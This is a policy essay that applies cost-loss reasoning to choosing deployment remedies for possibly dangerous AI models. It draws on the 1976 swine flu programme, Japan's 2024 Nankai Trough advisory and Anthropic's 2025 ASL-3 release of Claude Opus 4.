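The developer should switch to a stronger remedy when the additional harm it prevents exceeds its additional cost. Monitoring prevents harm worth 200p and costs 1, so it is worthwhile when p is above 0.5%. Restricted access prevents a further 400p and costs 9 more, so it becomes the better choice when p is above 2.25%. A pause prevents another 350p and costs 50 more, so it becomes the better choice when p is above about 14.3%.

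In this graduated response, the developer uses stronger remedies as the danger becomes more probable. A developer who thinks the model is probably safe, with p at 5%, should still restrict access.

A board that considers only a pause and an ordinary release will sometimes choose one of them when restricted access would cost less. Between those two options, a pause becomes worthwhile at about 6.3% (60 ÷ 950). At 5%, the board would release the model without any remedy, at an average total cost of 50, compared with 30 for restricted access. At 10%, it would pause the model at a cost of 65, compared with 50 for restricted access.

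Whether a remedy is worth its cost also depends on whose losses are counted. The developer pays for the remedy, but most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic would fall on other people. If the developer counted only a tenth of the harm, it would start monitoring at a 5% probability that the model is dangerous, instead of 0.5%, and would restrict access at 22.5%. It would never pause, even if it were certain of the danger. A company and a government can therefore choose different remedies even when they agree on the evidence.

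### The menu of remedies

Real developers have many more than three options. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, proposed a menu of them when GPT-4 was among the most capable models. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, and were concerned with dangers that a developer discovers after release, but most of the same tools are available at the release itself. Their five categories are restrictions on particular users, limits on how often people can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people may use it for, and shutdown. These fit the example roughly as follows:

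| Remedy in the example | Real options of a similar strength |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | Logging use, blocking individual abusers, capping the number of prompts per hour |
| Restricted access | Admitting only approved users, filtering dangerous outputs, removing the ability to fine-tune the model, limiting how far it can act on its own |
| Pause | Withdrawing the model, with no return until an independent review approves it |

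O'Brien and his co-authors treat monitoring as the way to find out that a correction is needed, not as a correction in itself. A log of suspicious requests prevents nothing until someone acts on it, for example by blocking an account. How well monitoring works therefore depends on how quickly the developer responds, and for attacks that unfold within minutes the response may have to be automatic.

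Developers can also combine remedies. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the options as a spectrum and recommends setting thresholds in advance for using them. The combined effect depends on how much the remedies' failures overlap. Two filters that each stop half of all attacks will together stop three-quarters if they fail independently, but only half if the same attacks get past both.

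O'Brien and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case. A company has filters that prevent misuse of its model, until attackers use another company's leaked model to find ways around them. The company considers keeping the service open only for approved customers, but attackers could break into those customers' accounts, so it withdraws the model completely. Withdrawal was justified despite its drawbacks because the partial remedies had lost most of their effectiveness.

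A remedy also becomes more disruptive as more customers depend on the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many customers depended on them. Withdrawing a model that runs inside thousands of products could break those products and send their owners to a competitor. In some industries, an interruption could lead to deaths. Companies can limit the disruption beforehand by arranging a fallback for critical customers, such as an older model, and by stating in contracts that the model may be restricted.

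### What another test is worth

A developer unsure which remedy to use may want to run another test first. Suppose p is 5% in the example, so the best choice is restricted access, at a total cost of 30. A new test would detect 90% of dangerous models but also wrongly flag 20% of harmless ones.

Out of 1,000 models in this position, 50 would be dangerous and 950 harmless. The test would flag 45 of the dangerous models and 190 of the harmless ones, or 235 in all, so a flagged model would have about a 19% chance of being dangerous (45 ÷ 235). The test would clear the other 765, including 5 dangerous ones, so a cleared model would have a 0.65% chance of being dangerous.

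These results call for different remedies. At 19% the developer should pause, at a total cost of about 69.6. At 0.65% it should only monitor, at a cost of about 6.2. The test flags 23.5% of models and clears 76.5%, so the average cost with the test is

0.235 × 69.6 + 0.765 × 6.2 ≈ 21

Without the test it was 30, so the test is worth about 9, before subtracting the expense of running it and the delay it causes. About four in five flags will be false alarms, but the developer is still right to pause after each one.

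If the developer holds the model back during the test, the delay can use up that benefit. Suppose the pause in the example lasts twelve weeks, so each week costs 5. Holding the model back for more than about 12 days would then cost more than the test gains, leaving aside any harm that the delay itself prevents. It costs less to release the model with restricted access, which was the best choice at 5% anyway, and then tighten or loosen access when the result arrives. This is a staged release, in which a small vetted group gets the model first and others get it as evidence and defences improve.

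A test is not worth waiting for if no result would change the decision. Suppose a test detects 60% of dangerous models and flags 40% of harmless ones. A flag would raise the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 7.3%, and a clear result would lower it to 3.4%. Restricted access is the best choice at both probabilities, so this test has no value here.

Taking such a test at face value can be worse than ignoring it. A company that paused after every flag and otherwise only monitored would face an average cost of about 43, compared with 30 if it ignored the test. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation* (2026) scores epidemic forecasts on the same principle, giving a forecast a negative score if acting on it costs more than acting on the historical frequency of the event.

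Waiting without any remedy is harder to justify. It can be right when the result will arrive soon, little harm can happen first, and acting later will be no more expensive or disruptive than acting now. An event organiser might wait for Friday's forecast before cancelling a Saturday concert if that forecast is usually much more accurate than earlier ones and cancelling on Friday costs only slightly more. Waiting is much less attractive if the caterers keep the whole fee for cancellations after Thursday. For an AI developer, acting later tends to become more expensive or disruptive as customers come to depend on the model.

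### Steps nobody can take back

Everything so far assumes that the developer can reverse its decision, which it can't do after publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own computers, so the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. O'Brien and his co-authors exclude openly published models from their proposal because the restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

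In the example, publishing the weights at a probability of 5% has an expected cost of 50, since no later remedy would work. Restricted access costs 30, so publication is worthwhile only if it brings extra benefits of more than 20. The benefits could be that large, since outside researchers can study open models and small companies can build on them. But if the developer keeps control of the model, runs the test and responds to the result, the average cost falls to 21, so the extra benefits of publishing now must exceed about 29. The additional 9 is the value of being able to respond to the test result, which the developer gives up when it publishes.

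If the model passes the test, the probability falls to 0.65%, and publishing has an expected loss of 6.5, compared with 6.2 for monitoring. Even a small benefit from openness would then make publishing the better choice. A developer that wants to publish therefore has a good reason to restrict access until the test is done, but much less reason to continue once the model has passed.

Remedies can be irreversible too. Deleting a model is the obvious example, but a long pause may also drive away customers for good or lead a company's best researchers to leave. When two remedies look about equally good in the calculation, the developer should usually choose the one that is easier to reverse.

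### Can anyone know the probability?

All these calculations need a value for p, and some critics doubt that anyone can supply one. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, as a car insurer does, or by using a reliable model of how the event comes about, as astronomers do for asteroids. They argue that neither is available for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgement. Those judgements varied widely in a 2022 forecasting tournament, where the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability of such an extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. The median among forecasters with strong track records on other questions was 0.38%.

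A forecaster's good track record is weak evidence that their estimates for rare events are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of everything but never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that this person was worse than a perfect forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

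They object to using forecasts of extinction in public policy, but accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. The objection also applies less to parts of the risk that are easier to study than extinction, such as how often a particular model breaks into a test network. But nobody has good data on how many people would try to use the model for a catastrophic attack, so the objection does apply to part of p.

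In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replies that governments have long regulated dangers they could not quantify precisely, including pandemics and climate change. He recommends "maximin", which means choosing the policy with the least bad worst case. In the example, the worst case is that the model is dangerous, and a pause then has the lowest total cost, at 110. But maximin ignores the probability p, so a pause would be the maximin choice whether p was 50% or one in a million. This makes maximin too blunt for choosing among remedies, although Tokson himself uses it to defend fairly modest safety requirements.

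The decision-maker often doesn't need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below the switching point, which is easier to judge. In the example, one expert might put p at 3% and another at 12%, but restricted access is the right choice under either estimate because both lie between 2.25% and 14.3%.

The same break-even reasoning works for other uncertain quantities. At a probability of 5%, restricted access has a lower expected loss than monitoring as long as it removes more than 38% of the harm, so the developer doesn't have to establish that it really removes 60%.

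People who cannot agree on which side of a switching point p lies can at least say how much of their uncertainty comes from ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes two measures for this. "Belief" measures the evidence that something will happen, and "plausibility" is what remains after subtracting the evidence that it won't.

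Lohn explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. You know that at least one side in six has a star, so the belief that you will roll a star is 1/6. Up to four sides might have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If someone asked you for a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have a star. That answer wouldn't show that you haven't seen half of the die.

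The distinction between belief and plausibility helps in interpreting a developer's verdict that it "cannot rule out" a capability. Such a verdict means the capability is plausible but doesn't settle how strongly to believe in it. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is that the harm will occur and how strong the evidence is that it won't. An evaluator might assign 1% of the weight to the harm occurring, 80% to it not occurring, and 19% to ignorance. The belief would then be 1%, and the plausibility, which also counts the ignorance, would be 20%.

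In simple cases, these two figures can give a reasonable range for p, and a decision-maker can then compare how badly each remedy might turn out within that range. Lohn warns that the figures can't always be treated as the lowest and highest possible values of p, especially when they come from combining the views of experts who contradict each other.

One way to do this is to calculate regret, which is how much more a choice costs than the best choice would have cost at the same probability. For values of p from 1% to 20%, the largest regrets in the example are at the two ends of the range:

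| Choice | Regret if p is 1% | Regret if p is 20% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1 | 130 | 130 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 91 | 91 |
| Restricted access | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| Pause | 51.5 | 0 | 51.5 |

Restricted access has by far the smallest maximum regret, so a developer that knew only that p was between 1% and 20% would still have a good reason to choose it.

This doesn't fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor, because somebody still has to choose the range. If its upper end were above 29%, a pause would have the smallest maximum regret, so an alarmed expert could change the decision by insisting on a higher limit. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. In the example, restricted access meets the first condition but not the second, since it costs 10 and achieves nothing if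 the probability is zero. Monitoring comes closer because it costs only 1. Their argument is therefore strongest against drastic remedies that depend on a particular risk estimate, and much weaker against low-cost or reversible ones.

### When a rival has an equal model

A remedy also loses efficacy if attackers can get the same help somewhere else. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model with no restrictions, and half of the attackers the developer would have stopped move to it. Each remedy then removes half as much harm, so the efficacy of restricted access, for example, falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

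Halving the efficacies doubles every switching point. Monitoring becomes worthwhile at a probability of 1%, restricted access at 4.5% and a pause at about 28.6%. At 3%, the developer should have restricted access before the rival's release, but should now only monitor its model. If nine-tenths of the attackers could move, a pause would not be better than restricted access even if the developer were certain the model was dangerous.

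A rival's release is therefore a legitimate reason to choose a weaker remedy, but developers can easily overuse it. It applies only if the rival's model is as capable, attackers can get access to it, and the release has already happened. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) warns that if companies count the expected risk from competitors' future models, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If the rival adopts the same restrictions, the remedy becomes more effective again. O'Brien and his co-authors want an industry-wide approach for a different reason: companies that put safety first may otherwise fall behind competitors that do not.

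Koessler and her co-authors also recommend expressing the increase in risk from a new model in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. But they point out that nobody has settled whether to compare the new model with a world without AI, with the company's own earlier models, or with everything that competitors already offer. If the baseline includes every existing model, a series of small increases could each look acceptable while the total became very large.

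### Setting thresholds in advance

A developer that does these calculations only after a worrying test will be under pressure to get a convenient answer. It can instead decide beforehand how much risk is too much. Koessler and her co-authors call this a risk threshold, meaning a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

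Unlike a capability threshold, a risk threshold addresses the harm itself. But estimates of AI risk are still unreliable, and capabilities are easier to measure. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend using both. A company should first define how much risk it will accept, then work out which capabilities would exceed that level, and base its decisions mainly on those capability thresholds. In the example, the developer would work out which test results correspond to a 2.25% chance of disaster and restrict access from that point.

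One proposal is for companies to let risk thresholds inform their decisions without determining them. Crossing a threshold need not automatically stop a release. It could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to test more thoroughly, perhaps with outside evaluators. A company can also set several thresholds. Many industries have an upper limit that nobody may exceed and, below it, a zone where the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit.

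That standard is stricter than the cost-loss rule, under which the developer stops adding remedies once the next one would cost more than the harm it would prevent. If a regulator took "grossly disproportionate" to mean more than three times the benefit, the developer in the example would have to pause at about 4.8% instead of 14.3%. Critics complain that the standard is vague and can lead to harmful risk aversion, and the exact multiple matters because it can move the threshold this much.

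Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, want companies to rely more on probabilities. They compared the cyber thresholds in published company frameworks and found that many rest on capability benchmarks or a few narrow scenarios, and are only weakly linked to evidence about real attacks. They propose Bayesian networks, diagrams of connected factors where each factor's probability depends on the factors that lead to it. When new evidence changes one part of the network, analysts can recalculate the rest. A developer could then update p after each test or reported attack, though the result would still depend on the developer's judgements.

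Whoever supplies those judgements may have a reason to keep them low, because a low estimate allows the model to be released. Koessler and her co-authors suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, one might judge how much the model helps someone obtain a pathogen, and another how much it helps them release it. Because no assessor would produce the total alone, it would be harder for any of them to aim for a figure just below the threshold.

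## Swine flu in 1976 and Japan's earthquake advisory of 2024

Governments acted on uncertain warnings long before anyone tested an AI model. In 1976 the United States set out to vaccinate its whole population against a flu that never spread. In 2024 Japan told people along its Pacific coast that a huge earthquake had become more likely, and a week later told them they could return to normal life. Japan had written down the stages of its response in advance, whereas the United States had a single plan that committed it to mass vaccination from the start.

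### From Fort Dix to the White House

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, an army training camp in New Jersey, fell ill with respiratory infections, and one died. Most of the flu cases were that winter's ordinary strain. But on 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, identified swine flu in four of the recruits, including the one who died. This worried the CDC for several reasons, according to Neustadt and Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair*, a study that the next health secretary commissioned. The virus had probably passed from person to person, and nobody under 50 was likely to have antibodies. Experts also believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans.

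Investigators then looked for more cases. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus, although only 13 had fallen ill. Nobody found an outbreak elsewhere in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad. The virus might have died out, or it might have been spreading unnoticed before a larger outbreak in the autumn.

On 10 March the CDC's director, David Sencer, put the evidence to the committee that advised the agency on vaccines. Most members privately thought the chance of a pandemic was between 2% and 20%, but they kept their figures to themselves and gave them to Neustadt and Fineberg only later. They agreed that a pandemic was possible and that manufacturers should start making vaccine. Over the next two weeks the warning went up through the government, and the officials who passed it on described it in quite different terms:

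| Date | Source | Likelihood of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most committee members, in private | 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | Sencer's memo to the health secretary, David Mathews | A "strong possibility" |
| 15 March | A health official, when Mathews asked for the probability | "Unknown" |
| 15 March | Mathews's note to the budget director | It "will" come, and may kill a million Americans |
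| 24 March | President Ford, in public | A "very real possibility" |

Mathews's note also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as the 1918 flu. Hardly anyone on the committee had expected a severe pandemic. If the virus had a 2% chance of spreading, and a 2% chance of being that deadly once it spread, the chance of another 1918 was 1 in 2,500. If both chances were 20%, it was 1 in 25. The president never saw either figure, though he would have had good reason to treat them differently.

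The word "unknown" strengthened the case for action. Mathews later said he took it to mean a probability above zero. He considered that enough, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that the risk had seemed too small to spend money on. Theodore Cooper, the assistant secretary for health, declined to give Ford a number, although he once offered "one to 99".

Before deciding, Ford met on 24 March with a group of outside scientists that included Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, the rival inventors of the two polio vaccines. He asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed, and everyone raised a hand. He asked for objections, and nobody spoke. He then offered to hear doubts in private, but nobody came. Several of the scientists assumed that he had already decided and that the meeting was a formality. Ford seems to have wanted their advice, and he took their silence for agreement.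 That afternoon he announced that the government would buy enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States".

### Two decisions treated as one

Part of this really was urgent. Manufacturers grew flu vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs, and they had just finished the next winter's supply. Sencer and Millar, who helped run the programme and defend it in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006), recall that the roosters were about to be slaughtered as usual. After that, the industry could not have resumed production for several months.

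Vaccinating people was much less urgent, since no vaccine would be ready before the summer. But in his memo, Sencer asked for a single "go or no go" decision on manufacture, planning and mass vaccination. Neustadt and Fineberg's central criticism is that these could and should have been separate decisions. In *Reflections*, the closing chapter of their study, they suggest that Sencer could have ordered the vaccine at once and made mass vaccination depend on a trigger that everyone could understand, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

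Russell Alexander, a member of the vaccine committee, had raised this possibility on 10 March. He thought doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies, and he asked what evidence would make the government stop and store the vaccine. The committee never answered him. Sencer, who chaired the meeting, had discussed stockpiling with his staff the day before and dismissed it. The four options in his memo did not include making the vaccine and waiting. Alexander was not among the scientists who met Ford.

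One of Ford's aides considered making the vaccine first and deciding later how to use it. Somebody at the health department told him that air travel would spread the virus too fast, and he dropped the idea. Another aide thought it pointless to make a busy president decide twice. Staff also feared that Sencer's memo would leak if Ford rejected it, and one described it as "a gun to our head". So Ford never seriously considered stockpiling the vaccine and setting a trigger for its use.

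There was a reasonable case against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to protect people, while an infection caused illness within days. When Sabin changed sides in June and argued for a stockpile, Sencer's staff replied that a pandemic strain could spread widely in less than two months and that most vaccination programmes took two to three months. By those figures, a government that waited for a second outbreak would have vaccinated many people too late.

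Supporters of a stockpile thought vaccination could go faster in a visible emergency. Sabin wanted to train local volunteers who could vaccinate a whole area in a day or two, and one state health commissioner later said his state could have done the job in six weeks. Nobody tested these claims. In its best week, the actual programme reached 6.4 million people. At that pace, vaccinating 146 million adults would have taken almost 23 weeks, though there was no visible outbreak to hurry people.

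If the pandemic had come, a stockpile would probably have protected fewer people than early vaccination, but many more than no vaccine at all. Sencer's staff rejected it because it might not work in time. Alexander had a more modest use in mind. He said the government could vaccinate Seattle if the flu reached Denver.

Waiting would not have saved much money. Sencer had budgeted $134 million, including $100 million for the vaccine, and stockpiling the vaccine would have cost most of that whether or not anyone used it. But by waiting, the government could have avoided both the risk of side effects in millions of people and a public commitment that was hard to withdraw. Sencer and Millar concede that a presidential initiative is harder to modify or stop.

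Other countries chose smaller responses. Britain vaccinated high-risk groups, kept a small stockpile and ran experiments to learn how severe the new virus was. Canada's advisers recommended vaccine for about half the population. The World Health Organization recommended waiting. *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the “Lessons” of 1976* (2010) attributes this choice mainly to member states' inability to make enough vaccine and the organisation's distrust of live-virus vaccines. Waiting looks wise in hindsight, but it relied on patchy disease surveillance, and if a pandemic had come, the vaccine would have arrived too late, as it did in 1957 and 1968. A policy of waiting requires stored vaccine and a reliable way to detect when to use it, and most countries had neither in 1976.

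### Forty million vaccinations and no pandemic

The government had hoped to start vaccinating in July. But in trials, a single dose either failed to protect children or gave many of them side effects. Insurers also refused to cover the manufacturers against lawsuits, so the companies would not bottle the vaccine. In August, Congress passed a law to solve the insurance problem after an unexplained illness killed people who had attended an American Legion convention in Philadelphia. For a few days it seemed the illness might be swine flu, but it was what is now known as Legionnaires' disease.

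Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic. Nine states suspended their programmes, and reporters began counting deaths among vaccinated people. The vaccine had not caused the deaths. A CDC official, Donald Millar, explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some would die soon after vaccination by chance. Neustadt and Fineberg think officials should have published this figure before the programme started, when it would have been much more convincing than after the first three deaths.

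In late November, doctors in Minnesota reported Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and sometimes fatal paralysis, in people who had recently been vaccinated. The CDC surveyed neurologists in eleven states and found signs of a higher rate among vaccinated people. On 16 December, with Ford's agreement, Cooper suspended the programme. Later data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about eleven times as likely, but the risk was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of death about 1 in 2 million. For 40 million vaccinations, that means about 380 cases and 20 deaths.

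The programme had vaccinated more than 40 million civilians in ten weeks, twice as many as had ever received flu vaccine in one season. But the pandemic did not come, and that autumn doctors found only one case of swine flu that they could not trace directly to pigs.

Sencer and Millar argue that the vaccine's benefit would have far outweighed its small risk if the virus had been spreading. They are surely right, and the same argument supports waiting for a trigger before vaccinating. If the government had held the vaccine back until a second outbreak, it would have exposed people to the risk of paralysis only when they were also gaining protection from a spreading virus.

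Schoenbaum, McNeil and Kavet (1976) found that the case for vaccination depended heavily on how many people accepted the vaccine. They collected experts' estimates and published their results the day before vaccination began. They used a 10% chance of an epidemic and estimated that one could cost more than $6 billion if nobody took precautions. The expected loss was therefore $600 million, over four times the programme's $137 million cost, so the cost-loss rule clearly favoured some response. But they also found that offering the vaccine to everyone was not the best choice. They considered a programme for adults aged 25 and over economically justifiable if more than 59% of them accepted.

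Acceptance was far lower than that. In August, 53% of Americans told Gallup they intended to be vaccinated, but only 40 million, about 27% of adults, were. Coverage reached 80% in some small states but was no more than 10% in other places. Perhaps more people would have come forward if the disease had appeared. That possibility was another reason to have the vaccine ready, but it does little to justify the programme the government ran.

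Sencer and Millar still believe it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, and they describe the government's choice as wise. But they accept that the decision to begin vaccinating on the evidence from Fort Dix alone is "worthy of serious question and debate". They therefore disagree with their critics less than one might expect. Almost everyone involved, including Alexander, wanted to make the vaccine.

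### Japan's two levels of alert

The Nankai Trough is a seabed zone off Japan's Pacific coast that produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 to 9 every 100 to 200 years. The next one could kill hundreds of thousands of people. Seismologists cannot predict when it will happen, but they know that a large earthquake sometimes precedes an even larger one nearby. *Be ready for huge earthquakes at intervals over time*, a leaflet from Japan's Cabinet Office, gives two examples. In 1854 a second great earthquake followed the first by about 32 hours, and in the 1940s the gap was about two years.

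After the earthquake and tsunami of 2011, Japan drew up rules for responding when the risk of such a disaster rises. According to Osaka City's *Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, when something abnormal happens along the trough, the Japan Meteorological Agency announces that it is investigating, and a panel of experts evaluates the data. The agency then issues a bulletin based on the panel's findings.

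The system has two levels of alert, an advisory and a more serious warning. According to *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024 against* (2024), a column on the scheme, an earthquake of at least magnitude 7 but below 8 in the expected source area leads to an advisory. Abnormal slow slipping of the fault can also trigger an alert. The government has also settled how the public should respond to each level. Under an advisory, people should check their usual preparations, and under a warning, those who could not escape a tsunami in time should leave for a week.

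The first advisory came on 8 August 2024, after a magnitude 7.1 earthquake off Miyazaki, at the western edge of the trough. The agency said that the chance of a great earthquake was higher than normal and stressed that this was not a prediction. Naoshi Hirata, the seismologist who chaired the panel, put the chance of a larger earthquake in the area in the next week or so at about one in several hundred, according to Science News' *Why Japan issued its first-ever mega-earthquake alert*.

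That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the ordinary risk. The Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Probability of the Next Megathrust Earthquake Along the Nankai Trough* gives a 70% to 80% chance of a magnitude 8 to 9 earthquake within 30 years. If the risk were the same every week, the weekly chance would be between 1 in 1,300 and 1 in 1,000. If "several hundred" is taken to mean 300, the advisory reported a three- to fourfold increase. The chance of no great earthquake that week was still above 99%.

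A small rise in probability can matter when the potential loss is large. Suppose a great earthquake would kill 200,000 people. A 1 in 300 chance of one during the week means about 670 expected deaths, compared with 150 to 200 in an ordinary week. Checking an evacuation route takes a few minutes, so it is worthwhile even if it saves only a small share of those lives. Emptying the coast for a week would be very expensive, and the evidence fell far short of justifying it.

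The government's request went to 707 municipalities in 29 prefectures, as *more possible big earth quake in japan* (2024) reports. It asked residents only to review their evacuation procedures and stay alert for a week, and did not tell them to leave home. Some went further and cancelled holidays on the coast. The prime minister, Fumio Kishida, cancelled a trip to Central Asia, according to China Daily (2024). On 15 August the government ended the advisory because nobody had observed anything abnormal along the trough, and reminded people that a great earthquake could still come at any time.

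The rule that triggered the advisory was crude. In Temblor's *Japan’s magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning. How likely is this scenario?*, the seismologists Toda, Stein and Sevilgen doubted that this earthquake had raised the risk much. The zone where it struck has an earthquake of about magnitude 7 roughly every 30 years, and these have probably not set off anything larger. If they are right, a careful study of the fault might not have supported the advisory.

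The one-week limit is also partly arbitrary. It would have covered the second earthquake of 1854 and missed the one in 1946 by almost two years. But the government could not have kept people on alert for two years, and a fixed limit let it stop without declaring the danger over. Ford had no similar way to stop his programme, which ended only when the vaccine itself came under suspicion.

Japan's rule was a good one even if Toda and his co-authors are right about this earthquake. A crude trigger does limited damage when it sets off a response that causes little disruption. The same trigger would be a poor basis for a week-long evacuation, and Japan requires something more serious before asking for one.

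### Do false alarms teach people to ignore warnings?

Sencer lost his job in early 1977. Neustadt and Fineberg feared that the swine flu programme had damaged the CDC's credibility. A television science reporter told them that the agency had been almost the last part of the federal government that journalists trusted, but had now "lost its innocence". They predicted that people would accuse it of crying wolf when it next proposed something new in preventive medicine.

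They offer much less evidence that ordinary people stopped listening. They thought the effect on general public opinion was small, and perhaps even favourable, since millions may have heard of flu vaccine for the first time. In February 1977, after another strain of flu broke out in a Miami nursing home, the government again released vaccine for high-risk groups. They describe damage mainly among doctors, journalists and politicians. That damage could still have been serious, because an agency needs those people's support for its next programme.

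Weather warnings provide better evidence because there are so many of them. In 2009 the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes in parts of the United States where different shares of past warnings had been false alarms. Where that share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more. The most natural explanation is that people ignored the warnings, but the study cannot show this directly because it counted casualties and did not observe what people did.

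LeClerc and Joslyn found a weaker effect in a 2015 experiment. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low. But reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to how often they followed the advice or how well they decided. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast improved both.

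These results are compatible, because large differences in the rate of false alarms probably affect people's behaviour, while small ones may not be noticeable. A forecaster who suppresses a few borderline warnings to protect their reputation may therefore gain very little trust, and will sometimes fail to warn people of a real storm. Telling people the odds seems more promising, but the experiment involved decisions about salting imaginary roads, and it does not show that odds would also help people decide whether to flee a tsunami.

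Japan's advisory is too recent, and such advisories are too rare, to show how people will respond to repeated ones. At the odds Hirata gave, an average of one in several hundred advisories would be followed by a great earthquake within a week. If earthquakes large enough to trigger an advisory come only every few decades, people may forget what it means before they grow tired of it.

### What does not carry over to AI

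The easiest part of these cases for a developer to copy is preparing separately from acting. For example, before the test results arrive, it can build the controls for restricted access and decide which results would lead it to use them.

Hirata could give a probability because seismologists have counted how often larger earthquakes follow those of about magnitude 7. Nobody has a comparable record of how often dangerous AI models lead to catastrophe. The flu experts had a short and misleading record, with good observations of only three pandemics, in 1918, 1957 and 1968. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist, wrote in February 1976 that pandemics came every eleven years and that another was due soon. At the committee's meeting in March, another expert argued that a pandemic had always followed a new strain. Three cases could not support either rule, but the apparent pattern made the experts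 more confident than they would have been if they had admitted they didn't know.

Japan's trigger was also easy to measure. Seismologists can usually agree on an earthquake's magnitude within hours, and no government official can change it by choosing another scoring rule, whereas METR could change its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol that way. A developer that wants a trigger as clear as magnitude 7 first needs a test whose result depends less on such choices.

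The trigger must also come before most of the harm. A second outbreak of swine flu would have been visible in hospitals while most of the country was still healthy. Someone who uses a model to plan an attack has reason to hide it, and the attack may be the first sign anyone else sees. Developers therefore have to rely more on tests and on catching attempts, and both can miss the danger.

Decision-makers also cannot copy the one-week limit of Japan's advisory. After a large earthquake, the extra risk of another fades by itself, so people can go back to the beach. A model that could help with an attack can still do so a month later, perhaps more effectively, because users will have found better ways to work with it. Restrictions on a model should therefore end when new evidence or better defences justify it, and a week without incident is weak evidence that the model is safe.

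## Biological risk in 2025, when safeguards came before proof

On the same day in May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 with its usual safeguards and Claude Opus 4, a more capable model, with a stricter set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Opus 4 was the first Anthropic model released under ASL-3, which the company had designed for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. But Anthropic said in its announcement that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 was such a model.

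Anthropic could instead have released Opus 4 with the usual safeguards, or held it back until more tests settled the matter. Its Responsible Scaling Policy counted against the first option, because it requires stricter safeguards not only when a model has reached a capability threshold, but also when Anthropic has not yet determined that the model is far enough below it.

### The tests behind the decision

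The system card describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 novices up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans. The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%.

The table compares the results of this trial and some of the other tests with those of Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model that Anthropic had released with its usual safeguards.

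| Test | Sonnet 3.7 | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | How Anthropic interprets the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial (uplift) | 1.53 | 1.70 | 2.53 | 2.8 or less is acceptable; 5 or more is a significant added risk |
| First long virology task | Lower | 0.55 | 0.83 | Below 0.5 rules the capability out; above 0.8 rules it in |
| Second long virology task | Lower | 0.635 | 0.72 | As above |
| Weapons questions answered better than experts | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 | 27 or more would be a concern |

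Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but the company decided it was too close to rule the capability out. That was sensible with groups this small. Anthropic gives the averages for the Opus 4 and control groups as 63% and 25%, each plus or minus 13 points. If the 13 points describe the spread among participants, the error in each average is about 4 points for a group of nine. Shifting the two averages by that much in opposite directions gives an uplift as low as 2.0 or as high as 3.3, a range that includes the threshold. If the 13 points are the error in the average itself, the range is much wider.

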